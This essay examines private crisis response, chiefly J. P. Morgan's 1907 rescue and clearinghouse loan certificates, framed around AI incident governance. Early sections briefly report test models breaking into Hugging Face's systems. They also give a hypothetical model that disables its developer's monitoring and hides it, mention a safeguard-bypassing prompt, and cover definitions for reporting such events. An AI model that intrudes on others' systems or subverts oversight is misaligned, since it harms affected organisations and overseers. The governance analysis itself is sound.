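# Private crisis response without public authority, and what it means for handling AI incidents

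## What it means to manage a crisis without public authority

Private crisis response is the handling of a systemic crisis by people, firms or associations that no law has put in charge. It has a long record in banking, where financiers and associations of banks lent money during panics, and a shorter one in computing, where companies and volunteers have coordinated the defence of networks since 1988. By 2026, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) were handling incidents of their own that affected other organisations.

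Six cases cover most of what managing a crisis without public authority involves. In the panic of 1907 the New York financier J. P. Morgan acted as lender of last resort, lending to sound institutions that were short of cash when nobody else would. American bank clearinghouses, through which banks settled their daily debts to one another, responded to panics by issuing loan certificates. Member banks borrowed these against collateral, and other members accepted them in place of cash. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive reports of attacks and flaws and coordinate repairs, usually without power to compel anyone. An industry coalition did similar work against the Conficker worm, a self-spreading program. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and that the two companies investigated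 the intrusion together. Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, share some warnings with one another and must give governments some reports. Some industries have set up self-regulatory organisations, which make and enforce rules for their members with or without a public supervisor. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring one for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

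### Systemic crises and the power to command

A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads from one organisation to others that depend on it, so that no single victim can stop it. Financial regulators have developed the idea furthest. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) uses "systemic" only for a disruption of financial services that is caused by damage to the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. A fall in share prices that makes people poorer does not qualify unless it also interrupts a service such as lending or payments.

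The same guidance uses three tests of an institution's systemic importance, which are its size, how easily others could replace what it does, and how closely their fortunes are tied to its own. In a weak economy, the failure of even a minor firm can set off a general loss of confidence that it would not have caused in a good year. The underlying problem is that each institution manages its own risks and returns and has little reason to consider the damage its failure would do to others. The tests apply fairly well to computing. A software component that thousands of companies use, and that none of them could replace within a week, is systemically important even if the firm behind it is tiny.

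Public authority is a legal power to give orders, and courts or elected bodies can hold those who use it to account. A bank supervisor's power to close a bank is one example. A private coordinator is a person, firm or association that organises a crisis response without public authority. Coordinators can ask, persuade, lend their own money and refuse to do business with those who won't cooperate, which can create considerable pressure. They cannot tax, seize property or order a stranger to comply.

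People may still obey a private coordinator that lacks public authority. In *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, Hall and Biersteker define authority as legitimised power and argue that it need not come from a state, since firms, standard-setters and charities have it where a wider public openly accepts their rules. On this view, a private coordinator may have authority of another sort.

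Private coordination begins when somebody asks others to act, or to pay, for the sake of the whole system. It is easily confused with outsourcing and with ordinary self-help. When a government outsources the running of a prison to a company, the staff are private, but their power comes from the government, which can cancel the contract. Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* distinguishes delegated authority, which states hand over, from entrepreneurial authority, which private actors build for themselves. Crisis coordinators mostly have the entrepreneurial kind. In self-help, a bank that calls in its loans to raise cash, or a company that repairs its own servers, decides only for itself. Self-help can even make a systemic crisis worse, because the cash that one frightened bank calls in is cash that another bank loses.

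In practice, private crisis response is hard to separate from government action. For any such arrangement, Hall and Biersteker ask whether the state delegated its authority, enabled someone else's, or let its own slip away. When a finance minister phones a banker to ask for help, the banker is no longer acting entirely independently, even without a contract.

### Why private parties step in

Private parties are often closest to the failure and often have the means to stop it. In a bank panic the means is cash, in a network attack it is skill and control of the machines, and in an AI emergency it is control over access to models and hardware. A developer can restrict or withdraw the model causing the trouble, and a company that rents out computing hardware can cut off the machines a runaway model would depend on, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points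 out. A government that cannot do these things itself has to ask the company to act or rely on a law passed beforehand.

Rivals also suffer if the failure spreads. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a disaster at one careless AI developer could bring public anger and heavy restrictions down on all of them, as accidents did in nuclear power. That gives rivals a reason to help contain the disaster. But the paper also infers that a firm has less reason to avoid a mistake if its competitors will bear most of the cost. The argument is a forecast by analogy, since no AI accident has yet had that effect on the industry.

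Another, more mundane reason is that nobody else has the job. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites work by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, where response networks formed during the crisis instead of before it. The paper recommends that governments name a lead institution in advance for each type of crisis. Where they have not, whoever acts first tends to end up in charge.

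### The free-rider problem

A firm can have a reason to want a rescue without having a reason to pay for one. Suppose five firms will each lose 10 if a crisis spreads, and a rescue costs 20. The rescue is well worth its price to the group, which stands to lose 50, but what each firm gains depends on how many others share the bill.

| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each firm that does not pay |
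|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | none left out |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | −10 | 10 |

No firm will pay alone, because it would spend 20 to avoid a loss of 10. The rescue becomes worthwhile for those who pay once three firms share the cost, but each of the five would rather be one of the two that pay nothing. If three hold back for that reason, the rescue fails and all five lose 10.

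This is a free-rider problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes as a situation where each member's incentive not to contribute jeopardises a good that the group could efficiently produce. It does not have to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing is the best choice whatever others do. In the example, a firm that knew two others would pay only if it joined them should pay 6.7 to save 10. Each firm's best choice therefore depends largely on what it expects the others to do. A coordinator with no legal power can help by collecting pledges that bind only if enough others sign, so that each signer knows its money won't be wasted.

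The weak point is the coordinator's threat to walk away unless all five firms sign. If one firm refuses, the other four would still gain by going ahead at 5 each. The firm that refused can work this out, so it may decide that the threat is a bluff.

Coordination also gets harder as the group grows. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand can hardly do so. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this point in 1965 and suggested attaching a private benefit to taking part, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance. A state can simply penalise those who don't take part, but private coordinators have to rely on benefits they can withhold, reputation, and better information about what others will do.

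Mengesha (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Readiness for a crisis benefits nearly everyone, but the burden falls on the companies that must slow development, narrow the use of a product or keep staff on standby, so he expects too little preparation. He also cites laboratory games about climate change, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among players who preferred to cooperate. This limits the five-firm example, where everybody knows the 10 and the 20, because nobody knows such figures in an actual crisis. Mengesha's case about AI companies is theoretical, and he does not measure what they spend on preparation. His remedy still depends on a public authority, which would keep a register where companies and agencies file their if-then plans before a crisis.

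### Sharing, reporting and response

Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response need different institutions, but people who discuss AI incidents often conflate them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguishes them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, usually voluntary and in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing the event and repairing the damage, often within hours.

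Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards. Warning rival developers, whose models may have the same weakness, is information sharing. If someone then uses the prompt to cause serious harm, and the law requires the developer to notify a government office, the notice is incident reporting. Blocking the accounts involved, withdrawing the model and fixing the weakness is incident response.

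Private coordinators can organise information sharing and response themselves, but reporting in this sense requires an authority to receive the report. A company's voluntary message to a CERT therefore counts as information sharing, even though it is commonly called a report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not create any capacity to respond, which seems right. It also argues that broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that near misses, events that almost caused harm, belong mostly in voluntary channels. The worry about volume is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports.

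### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system, or its misuse, causes harm or comes close to causing it. Official definitions are often narrower, and near misses are the main point of dispute. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew up the version of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Theirs requires actual harm, direct or indirect, to one of the following:

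- people's health
- the running of critical infrastructure
- human rights, or rights that the law protects, including labour and intellectual property rights
- property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard", and near misses fall there.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events. The European Union's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which must involve actual harm. California's statute SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses the term "critical safety incident". Most categories of these incidents require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test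 designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The differences affect which events must be reported. If a model in ordinary use disables its developer's monitoring and hides the fact, and staff shut it down before anyone comes to harm, the OECD classes the event as a hazard. Under the European Act it is not a serious incident. In California the developer must report it if it shows the required increase in risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now includes coverage of near misses among its six criteria for judging a country's reporting arrangements.

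Most AI incidents are not systemic crises. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice has caused an incident, but the harm is limited to that person unless the same fault is reaching thousands of others. The OECD's closest term to "systemic crisis" is "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

### The right to decide and the interests served

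Two questions arise whenever private people manage a crisis: who gave them the right to decide, and whose interests did they serve?

The question of right concerns legitimacy, which can mean either that a body has the right to decide for others or that the people affected believe it does. Hall and Biersteker work with belief and consent, and say that consent may come from "persuasion, trust, or apathy". Apathy is a weak basis for legitimacy. People who never learned that somebody was deciding for them have not objected, but it would be odd to say that they agreed.

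The question of interests covers self-dealing, which is using a position of trust in a crisis for one's own gain, and capture, which is steering a body meant to serve the public towards the interests of those it oversees. Honest coordinators can also leave other people's losses out of their decisions. The five firms counted only their own losses, which totalled 50, so they would sensibly refuse to pay 60 for a rescue. But if the crisis would cost their customers another 100, the rescue would be worth paying for.

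Self-dealing is hard to judge because a rescuer's profit may be what makes the rescue happen. Suppose a sixth firm is failing, and its assets would be worth 25 in calm times. One of the five offers to pay the whole 20 if it can keep those assets. It avoids its own loss of 10 and gains 5 on the assets, and the other four are safe without paying anything. The profit solves the free-rider problem in the same way as Olson's insurance discount. But the owners of the sixth firm, who had no time to look for another buyer, lose 5 on the sale.

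## One financier's rescue: J. P. Morgan in the panic of 1907

In 1907 the United States had no central bank, and no law required anyone to lend to a sound bank in a panic. The Treasury, the banks and private individuals all held reserves of cash, but no formal channel connected them. The introduction to *Before the Fed* (Moen and Rodgers, 2025) describes how J. P. Morgan came to fill the gap. He headed J. P. Morgan & Co., an investment bank that worked mainly through syndicates, which are temporary groups of investors who share a loan or bond issue. He had used syndicates to raise emergency loans in several earlier crises. By October 1907 he was seventy and semi-retired.

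### Trust companies and the clearinghouse

The panic of 1907 centred on New York's trust companies. Like banks, they took deposits that customers could withdraw in cash on demand. But they held state charters and could buy shares and property directly, which national banks could not legally do. They also paid depositors more interest, partly because they left little cash idle. Moen and Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, put the trusts' reserves at around 5 percent of deposits, against 25 percent for national banks. Stockbrokers depended on the trusts for loans without collateral, which they repaid by the end of the day.

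The New York Clearing House, to which the city's main banks belonged, was the nearest thing to a lender of last resort. It lent to members in trouble, but most trust companies were not members. They could have joined in 1903 if they had agreed to keep cash worth 10 percent of their deposits. According to Tallman (2012), in a survey also titled *The Panic of 1907*, they did not think quicker cheque clearing justified holding that much cash, since their customers wrote few cheques. They seem to have put little value on the prospect of a rescue. By 1907 the trust companies held nearly a third of the city's deposits.

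### The copper corner and Knickerbocker Trust

On 16 October 1907 two speculators, F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, failed to corner United Copper, which means buying enough of its shares to dictate the price to anyone who needed them. Both men controlled banks, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Clearing House examined those of the banks that were members, lent to them, announced that they were solvent and forced Heinze and Morse out. The runs on those banks soon stopped.

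On Friday 18 October the public learned that Charles Barney, the president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, was an associate of Morse, and a run began on Knickerbocker too. On Sunday Barney went to Morgan's home, but Morgan refused to see him. On Monday the Clearing House turned down a request for a loan to Knickerbocker because it was keeping its money for members. Moen and Tallman say that Knickerbocker was not a member, but *A Vote of No Confidence*, a chapter of Robert Bruner and Sean Carr's history of the panic, lists it as one of three trust companies that were. If Bruner and Carr are right, the refusal is much harder to explain.

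Knickerbocker's directors removed Barney the same day. The National Bank of Commerce, which had been clearing Knickerbocker's cheques and lending it money to meet withdrawals, announced that it would stop. It had good reason, since it would have had to wait for repayment alongside ordinary depositors if Knickerbocker closed. On Tuesday 22 October, after paying out about $8 million, Knickerbocker closed. It held only about 2 percent of the city's deposits, but its closing showed depositors at every other trust company that those companies had no one backing them.

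### Two weeks of emergency lending

The next run was at the Trust Company of America, and Morgan's partner George Perkins may have helped to start it. *A Lion In The Street*, American Heritage's narrative history of the panic, recounts that Perkins issued a reassuring statement on the night of 22 October, and that some newspapers quoted him as calling the company "the chief sore point". Perhaps because of this, long lines of depositors were waiting when it opened on 23 October. Its president, Oakleigh Thorne, had collected $11 million in cash. By one o'clock he had $1.2 million left, and by a quarter past two, $180,000.

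Morgan had meanwhile called the heads of the other trust companies to his office. Many of them had never met. The heads of the strongest companies said the trouble was none of their business. Morgan left them arguing. He, George Baker of the First National Bank and James Stillman of the National City Bank sent cash to Thorne every few minutes until closing at three, taking his company's best securities as collateral. Late that evening the other trust companies agreed to support a $10 million fund for Thorne's company.

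On 24 October the panic reached the stock exchange. Trust companies that needed cash were calling in their loans, and brokers could not borrow to settle the day's trades. The annual interest rate on overnight loans reached 100 percent. The president of the exchange told Morgan that it would have to close. Morgan summoned the leading bankers to a two o'clock meeting, and by 2:16 they had pledged $25 million, including $5 million from Stillman's bank. Brokers borrowed $18 million of it within half an hour. This first money pool charged 60 percent a year, but the lack of loans had threatened brokers more than the rate did, since borrowing $100,000 overnight at 60 percent cost only about $170.

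Morgan organised a second, smaller pool on 25 October. He also warned speculators betting on falling prices that he would "crush" them if they tried to break the market. He had no legal power to stop them, but nobody seems to have doubted that he could.

On 26 October the Clearing House began issuing loan certificates to stand in for cash, and its banks restricted withdrawals. Morgan had strenuously objected to the certificates before he accepted them. The economist O. M. W. Sprague, writing in 1910, considered the delay in issuing them the Clearing House's worst mistake of the panic, and Tallman describes the money pools as "inefficient and clumsy". If they are right, Morgan's lending partly made up for a delay he had supported.

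Two days later Morgan agreed to raise $30 million for New York City, which had failed to sell its debt that summer and was in danger of missing its payroll. He required 6 percent interest and a promise of fiscal reform from city officials. A private banker was setting conditions for an elected government, though the city had few other sources of money.

Meanwhile, the runs on the Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust continued, and tellers paid out as slowly as they could. Perkins asked John D. Rockefeller to pledge half of a $40 million fund for the two companies. He pointed out that this would make a good impression in Washington while the government was pursuing Rockefeller's Standard Oil in the courts. Rockefeller declined.

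On the night of Tuesday 5 November, Morgan had the executives of the two struggling trust companies, the heads of the other trust companies and the finance committee of US Steel in separate rooms of his library. US Steel was considering a purchase that would save Moore & Schley, a large brokerage whose failure might have set off a general collapse. Morgan's side made it known that the purchase would go ahead only if the trust companies together raised $20 million for the two struggling ones. They agreed by three in the morning. In return, the two companies had to place 66 percent of their shares in the hands of trust company heads whom Morgan would name.

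The coordinator in the five-firm example could only threaten to abandon the rescue, and the firms could tell it was a bluff. Morgan could withhold something else the trust companies needed, the rescue of Moore & Schley, unless they paid. His threat was not wholly credible either, because Moore & Schley's collapse would have hurt him too, but none of the trust company presidents refused to pay.

### Who supplied the money

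In *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic*, Moen and Rodgers (2022) calculate from the firm's records that Morgan organised about $96 million in emergency finance.

| Date agreed | Recipient | Sum ($ million) | Annual interest | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Stock exchange brokers | 25 | 60% | New York banks |
| 25 October | Stock exchange brokers | 10 | 35% | New York banks |
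| 28 October | New York City | 30 | 6% | Clearinghouse certificates, backed by First National and National City |
| 6 November | Moore & Schley | 25 | 6% | US Steel bonds, exchanged for shares |
| 6 November | Two trust companies | 6 | 6% | A syndicate of banks |

The final row is small because it leaves out the $14 million that the trust companies raised towards the $20 million. The syndicate books of Morgan's firm show direct pledges of about $1.5 million, less than 2 percent of the total, although the press believed he had put in $50 million of his own money. He contributed almost entirely through persuasion and a reputation that made other people willing to lend.

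His loans were also a modest part of the whole response. Moen and Rodgers compare them with $458 million in clearinghouse paper across the country and a $220 million increase in the money supply, $90 million of it from extra gold. They suggest that the timing of Morgan's loans may have mattered more than their size, because they came near the start. That seems reasonable for the stock exchange, which might well have closed on 24 October without him. The recession was still severe, with industrial output falling by 17 percent in 1908.

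### What the Treasury could and could not do

George Cortelyou, the Secretary of the Treasury, came to New York on the evening of 22 October and worked closely with Morgan's group. The law let him deposit government cash in banks but not in trust companies, where the runs were happening. Unlike a central bank, he could not create money, so he could deposit only what the government's budget surplus allowed. Tallman judges that Cortelyou had effectively used up this money by 25 October, before the loan to the city or the rescue of the two trust companies.

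Cortelyou got round the first limit by agreeing that banks could lend the government's deposits to trust companies, provided that they used the money to support the Trust Company of America. This broke the deadlock among the trust company presidents on 23 October. Bruner and Carr, in the magazine *Financial History* (2023), estimate that Cortelyou deposited between $54 million and $64 million in national banks across the country, with at most $34 million going to seven large New York banks. *Before the Fed* records that Morgan advised him on where to place $25 million. Large New York banks also supplied the money pools, so some of the cash in the private rescue was probably the government's.

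State officials also had powers, but they were of little use. Governor Charles Evans Hughes considered ordering all banks to close for two days. Every banker in Morgan's group except Morgan liked the idea, but Hughes then decided that he lacked the authority. The state superintendent of banks could close a trust company, and he threatened to close both of the struggling ones unless they paid depositors faster. Closing them would have spread the panic. A few days later, Morgan's group persuaded him to let Lincoln Trust keep paying slowly.

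The rescue was therefore privately led and mostly privately funded, but it relied on public cash from the second day. Moen and Rodgers, in *Financial History* (2026), add a political reason why the Treasury was a poor substitute for a central bank. Any Secretary who helped particular banks risked being accused of favouritism, and in the panic of 1884 the Treasury made no deposits.

### How Morgan chose whom to save

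A lender of last resort is supposed to help solvent institutions, meaning those whose assets would cover their debts if sold in calm conditions. Morgan sent a small team of younger bankers, including Benjamin Strong of Bankers Trust, to examine the companies' assets. Strong later became the first head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

The examiners had very little time. At Knickerbocker, Strong could not tell whether the company was solvent before its cash ran out, although a committee of its own directors had concluded that it was. (American Heritage reports that the examiners found it unsound, but Moen and Tallman and Moen and Rodgers both say Strong reached no conclusion.) At the Trust Company of America, the review was cursory and took four hours. Morgan asked one of the examiners whether the company was solvent, was told that it probably was, and decided that this was "the place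 to stop this trouble". He appointed no committee for New York City or the stock exchange.

Much the same uncertainty thus led Morgan to refuse help one day and lend the next. Moen and Rodgers think his past dealings explain the difference. They compared his answers to the six requests for help he received with the examining committees' findings and with how each applicant had done in his syndicates before the panic. The syndicate books cover thirty years. All of Morgan's decisions fit his earlier experience with the applicant, but fewer fit the committees' findings.

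On this account, Morgan's refusal to help Knickerbocker goes back to a failed salmon-canning deal. In 1901 Barney led a syndicate to finance Pacific Packing & Navigation, which planned to merge the Pacific coast's salmon canneries into a monopoly. His offering circular indicated that the largest obstacle, the Alaska Packers Association, was expected to join. After the investors had committed their money, he revealed that it would not, and Alaska Packers then drove the new company out of business in a price war. Morgan lost $217,184, or 43 percent of his investment. He had reason to remember the loss, since only ten of his nearly 200 syndicates between 1901 and 1907 lost money. Thorne, by contrast, had helped one of Morgan's railways buy a vital stretch of line in some secrecy. New York City and Grant Schley of Moore & Schley had both taken part in profitable deals with Morgan.

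The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six cases and a single refusal, and Moen and Rodgers say they have too few data for a statistical test. Other explanations also fit. Knickerbocker was the first trust company to ask for help, and Morgan had seen the effects of its closing by the time Thorne asked. Perkins later said of the two trust companies that "we hadn't any use for their management" and that the group had saved them only to prevent runs elsewhere, which does not sound like a favour to friends. The historian Mary O'Sullivan, whom Moen and Rodgers cite, points out that Knickerbocker had invested heavily in industrial securities, which were less reliable as collateral than railway bonds.

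Moen and Rodgers also looked for favouritism in the bond market. If traders expected Morgan to rescue his own clients, the bonds he had underwritten should have held up better than others. They tracked the weekly yields of 22 railway bonds, half of them Morgan's, from July 1907 to April 1908, allowing for changes in overnight interest rates and in the yield on British government bonds. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. Once the rescues were public, yields on the riskier bonds were 0.16 percentage points higher for Morgan's group and 0.36 points higher for the others. Among the safer bonds the difference was negligible.

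This evidence supports the theory only weakly. The riskier bonds of other bankers yielded nearly one percentage point more than Morgan's over the whole period, so traders already thought them weaker. Weaker bonds would probably fall further in a panic whoever was lending. In the version of the test that isolates the effect of the rescues on Morgan's bonds, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

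Knickerbocker reopened in March 1908. Moen and Rodgers take this as a sign that Morgan's distrust of Barney may have misled him, and they speculate that a loan to Knickerbocker might have prevented the panic. But the company reopened with $2.4 million of new capital, so its state in March does not prove that it was solvent in October 1907. Lincoln Trust, which Morgan did save, turned out to be as much as $1 million short of what it owed its depositors. Solvency alone does not seem to explain why he treated the two so differently.

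### The Tennessee Coal and Iron purchase

The brokerage Moore & Schley had borrowed from banks against shares in the Tennessee Coal & Iron Company, a small independent steelmaker that Schley and his partners controlled. The loans were falling due, and the firm needed about $25 million. The shares were quoted at around $130, but hardly anyone had traded them for some time. If the banks had tried to sell, the price would probably have dropped by $50 or $60, ruining the firm and perhaps causing a wider market collapse.

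A lawyer for Schley's group proposed that US Steel buy the shares with its own bonds, which investors trusted, so that nobody would need to find cash. Morgan dominated US Steel, the largest steel company in the country. Some members of its finance committee feared an antitrust suit, and Henry Clay Frick argued that the Tennessee company's costs were too high. Morgan replied that its coal and ore alone were worth the price. The committee first offered $90 a share or a loan of $5 million, but the brokers answered that neither would save them. On Sunday 3 November it offered $100 a share, on condition that President Theodore Roosevelt approved, that the sale would definitely save Moore & Schley, and that someone settled the trust companies' problem.

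Frick and US Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, left at once for Washington and saw Roosevelt the next morning. The Public's *The President and the Steel Trust* (1909) reprinted the letter in which Roosevelt described the meeting to his Attorney General. Frick and Gary did not name the firm in danger. They said US Steel would not ordinarily buy the shares, because it would gain little from them, and that its portion of the country's steel properties would stay below 60 percent. Roosevelt answered that he could not advise them to buy but felt it "no public duty of mine to interpose any objection". The market rallied after the news leaked.

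Roosevelt agreed informally within hours, relying on the buyers' account of the facts. That account is hard to reconcile with what Morgan had told the finance committee two days earlier about the coal and ore.

In January 1909 the Senate asked the Attorney General either to prosecute US Steel over the purchase or to explain why not. Roosevelt took responsibility for every detail of the transaction and ordered the Attorney General not to give reasons, saying the Senate had no right to demand them. Senator Charles Culberson replied that it did not matter what Roosevelt had suggested, because "the law was violated just the same". According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Memorandum from the Office of the Attorney General*, the Attorney General had advised that there was no reason to prosecute, with a caveat about similar acquisitions before or after this one. In 1911 a House committee asked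 Perkins whether Morgan and his associates could control panics as they pleased. Perkins said that Morgan had succeeded "because people believed in him".

The government sued in October 1911 to break up US Steel. Its petition, *United States of America vs. United States Steel Corporation and Others* (Vreeland, Wickersham and Dickinson, 1911), named Morgan, Perkins, Gary and Frick among the defendants. In 1920 the Supreme Court found that the corporation had never achieved a monopoly and refused to dissolve it. In the court's opinion, Justice McKenna gave the Tennessee purchase a single paragraph and called it a digression. Roosevelt's approval "did not make it legal", he wrote, but it gave assurance of its legality, and it would be an "extreme accusation" to attribute unworthy motives to a company that had relieved an emergency. He declined to go into the dispute over the reasons for the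 purchase, so the court never examined whether the emergency had required this particular sale or this price.

### Self-dealing and losses

The case that Morgan was self-dealing is strongest for US Steel's purchase of Tennessee Coal and Iron. He organised the rescue, dominated US Steel and pressed its reluctant committee to go ahead. His ultimatum to the trust companies also tied their safety to the sale. US Steel paid $100 for shares quoted at about $130, but they might have fetched only $70 or $80 in a forced sale, so whether it got a bargain depends on which price is used for comparison. Frick resisted the purchase and the sellers' lawyer proposed it, and both facts count against a planned grab. Naclerio's essay *The Panic of 1907: How J.P. Morgan Took Over Wall Street* takes a harsher view and holds that no man gained as much power from the panic as Morgan did.

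Moen and Rodgers's 2026 article reports that Morgan's firm lost $21.5 million in 1907, almost as much as it had earned in the previous three years. The trust company syndicate gave Morgan the most trouble. When the trust companies raised only $14 million of their $20 million, he formed a syndicate of banks for the other $6 million, but four of its members temporarily backed out. He had to put in half a million dollars of the firm's money. The loans took almost a year to pay off, while most crisis loans took under 90 days. The firm also lost about $400,000 on a loan to the Sovereign Bank of Canada.

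These losses show that the rescue was not an easy way to make money, but they do not clear Morgan of the charge. None of the rescue loans seems large enough to explain the $21.5 million loss, which may have been only a fall in the value of what the firm already owned. In that case Morgan had a great deal to lose if the panic went on, which gave him both a motive for the rescue and a private interest in how it went. Any gain from the Tennessee company's coal and ore would have gone to US Steel's shareholders, so it would not appear in his firm's result for the year.

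The national banks were the clearest winners. Between August and December 1907, New York's trust companies lost over 36 percent of their deposits, while the city's national banks gained about 6 percent. By November 1908, deposits were nearly 50 percent above their pre-panic level at the national banks but only 5 percent above it at the trust companies. When Morgan died in 1913, he held $3.15 million of shares in Baker's First National Bank and $600,000 in Stillman's National City, though he also owned shares in two trust companies. The runs would have moved deposits to the national banks whoever had led the rescue, so the shift is weak evidence of a plan.

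## Rescue by a members' club: bank clearinghouses and their loan certificates

Morgan's rescue in 1907 depended on one man and the people he could persuade. Bank clearinghouses also rescued banks, but they were standing associations with written rules. New York's had lent to its members in emergencies since 1860. The city's banks had set it up a few years earlier to save time on cheques, but handling cheques together every day exposed each member to all the others, which gave them a reason to keep one another from failing.

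### The daily clearing

When a customer of Bank B deposits a cheque from an account at Bank A, Bank A owes Bank B the money. Before clearinghouses, porters settled such debts by carrying gold and notes across town, one pair of banks at a time. *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* (Hoag, 2016) gives an example in which Bank A owes Bank B $100 and Bank B owes Bank A $300. If the porters meet in one place, they need to move only the $200 difference.

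In a clearinghouse with sixty members, each bank totals the cheques it has brought and those brought against it, then pays or receives the difference in a single sum. These sums came to between 2 and 5 percent of the cheques' value, according to Timberlake's *Clearing House Currency* (2014).

The banks exchanged cheques first and paid the differences later in the day. If a bank failed in between, the loss could fall on a bank that had never accepted one of its cheques. The New York Clearing House did not cover such losses. It had almost no money of its own, and its constitution limited its duty to passing on whatever the debtor banks paid in. Members therefore cared a good deal about which other banks belonged.

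### How a loan certificate worked

Banks normally paid these differences in gold or government notes, which were what depositors wanted in a panic. A bank could pay with a loan certificate instead. James Cannon, a New York banker who sat on the Clearing House's loan committee in 1907, described the procedure for the National Monetary Commission (1910), an inquiry that Congress set up after the panic.

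1. The members voted to issue certificates and appointed a loan committee, usually of five bank officers, which met every morning at the clearinghouse.
2. A bank that wanted certificates brought collateral, mostly its business customers' promises to pay, along with some bonds and shares. The committee could turn the collateral down or ask for more.
3. The committee issued certificates for up to 75 percent of the collateral's market value. The discount protected the other members if the collateral later lost value.
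4. The bank used the certificates in place of cash to pay what it owed at the daily settlement.
5. It paid interest, at 6 percent a year in New York in 1907, to whichever member held each certificate. The holder could keep the certificate or use it to pay a deficit of its own on a later day.
6. Once the bank had enough cash, it gave notice that interest would stop on a set date, redeemed its certificates and took back its collateral.

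The interest rate on the certificates was high enough that banks wanted to redeem them as soon as a panic had passed. New York's loan committee was also stricter than its rules required. In 1907 it took collateral worth $151.7 million for $101 million of certificates, a discount of about a third. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) reports these figures from the Clearing House's archives.

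If a bank failed and its collateral did not cover its certificates, the other members shared the loss. New York divided it in proportion to each bank's capital and surplus (the owners' money plus profits kept in the business). Boston divided it in proportion to the value of the cheques each bank had sent through the clearing over the previous year, so the heaviest users paid the most.

Members had to accept loan certificates from one another. When Chemical National Bank refused, the Clearing House suspended it for three months. Expulsion would have been worse, because the public would have taken it as a sign that the bank was unsound. The association used these penalties to handle the free-rider problem. A member could choose not to borrow, but if it refused to help a borrower, it would lose access to the clearing it needed every day.

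### A bank short of cash

Suppose a bank opens for the day with $600,000 in cash. Its depositors withdraw $250,000 over the counter, and it owes the other members $500,000 at the clearing. Its loans may all be good, but it cannot turn them into cash by the afternoon. It could demand repayment from stockbrokers, who would have to sell shares in a falling market, or it could close. Instead it takes $400,000 of its customers' promissory notes to the loan committee and receives $300,000 in certificates.

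| | Without certificates | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at opening | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Paid to depositors in cash | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Owed to other banks and due in cash | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Paid to other banks in certificates | none | $300,000 |
| Cash at close | $150,000 short | $150,000 left |

The certificates cost the bank about $1,500 a month in interest. If the bank fails before redeeming them and the committee can sell the collateral for only $240,000, $60,000 is still owed. If the failed bank has no other assets to cover it, a member with 5 percent of the group's capital and surplus would lose $3,000.

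The certificates brought no new cash into the city. The banks that would have received $300,000 in cash received certificates instead, so they had $300,000 less cash to pay their own depositors. The scheme worked well when a few banks were short and the rest had cash to spare, but it could not satisfy depositors who were withdrawing cash from every bank at once.

### Suspending cash payments

In 1873, 1893 and 1907 New York's banks also suspended cash payments, meaning they stopped exchanging deposits for cash or did so only in small amounts. Depositors kept their balances and could still pay by cheque. A bank could certify a cheque to confirm that it would honour it, and from 1873 the members stamped certified cheques "Payable through the Clearing House". The recipient could deposit the cheque at another member bank but could not demand cash for it. Once a large bank suspended, the others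 had to follow because nobody was depositing cash with them any more.

Clearinghouses in several cities outside New York organised full or partial suspensions, so Gorton and Tallman are wrong to write that the clearinghouse never organised or announced one in these panics. The National Monetary Commission volume records that Boston's association voted in September 1873 to suspend currency payments. In 1893 the members in New Orleans agreed to pay no customer more than $100 in a day, and those in Birmingham, Alabama, lowered a similar limit from $100 to $50 and set a penalty for any bank that exceeded it. The claim is doubtful even for New York, since Sprague regarded the Clearing House's stamping rule as a partial suspension.

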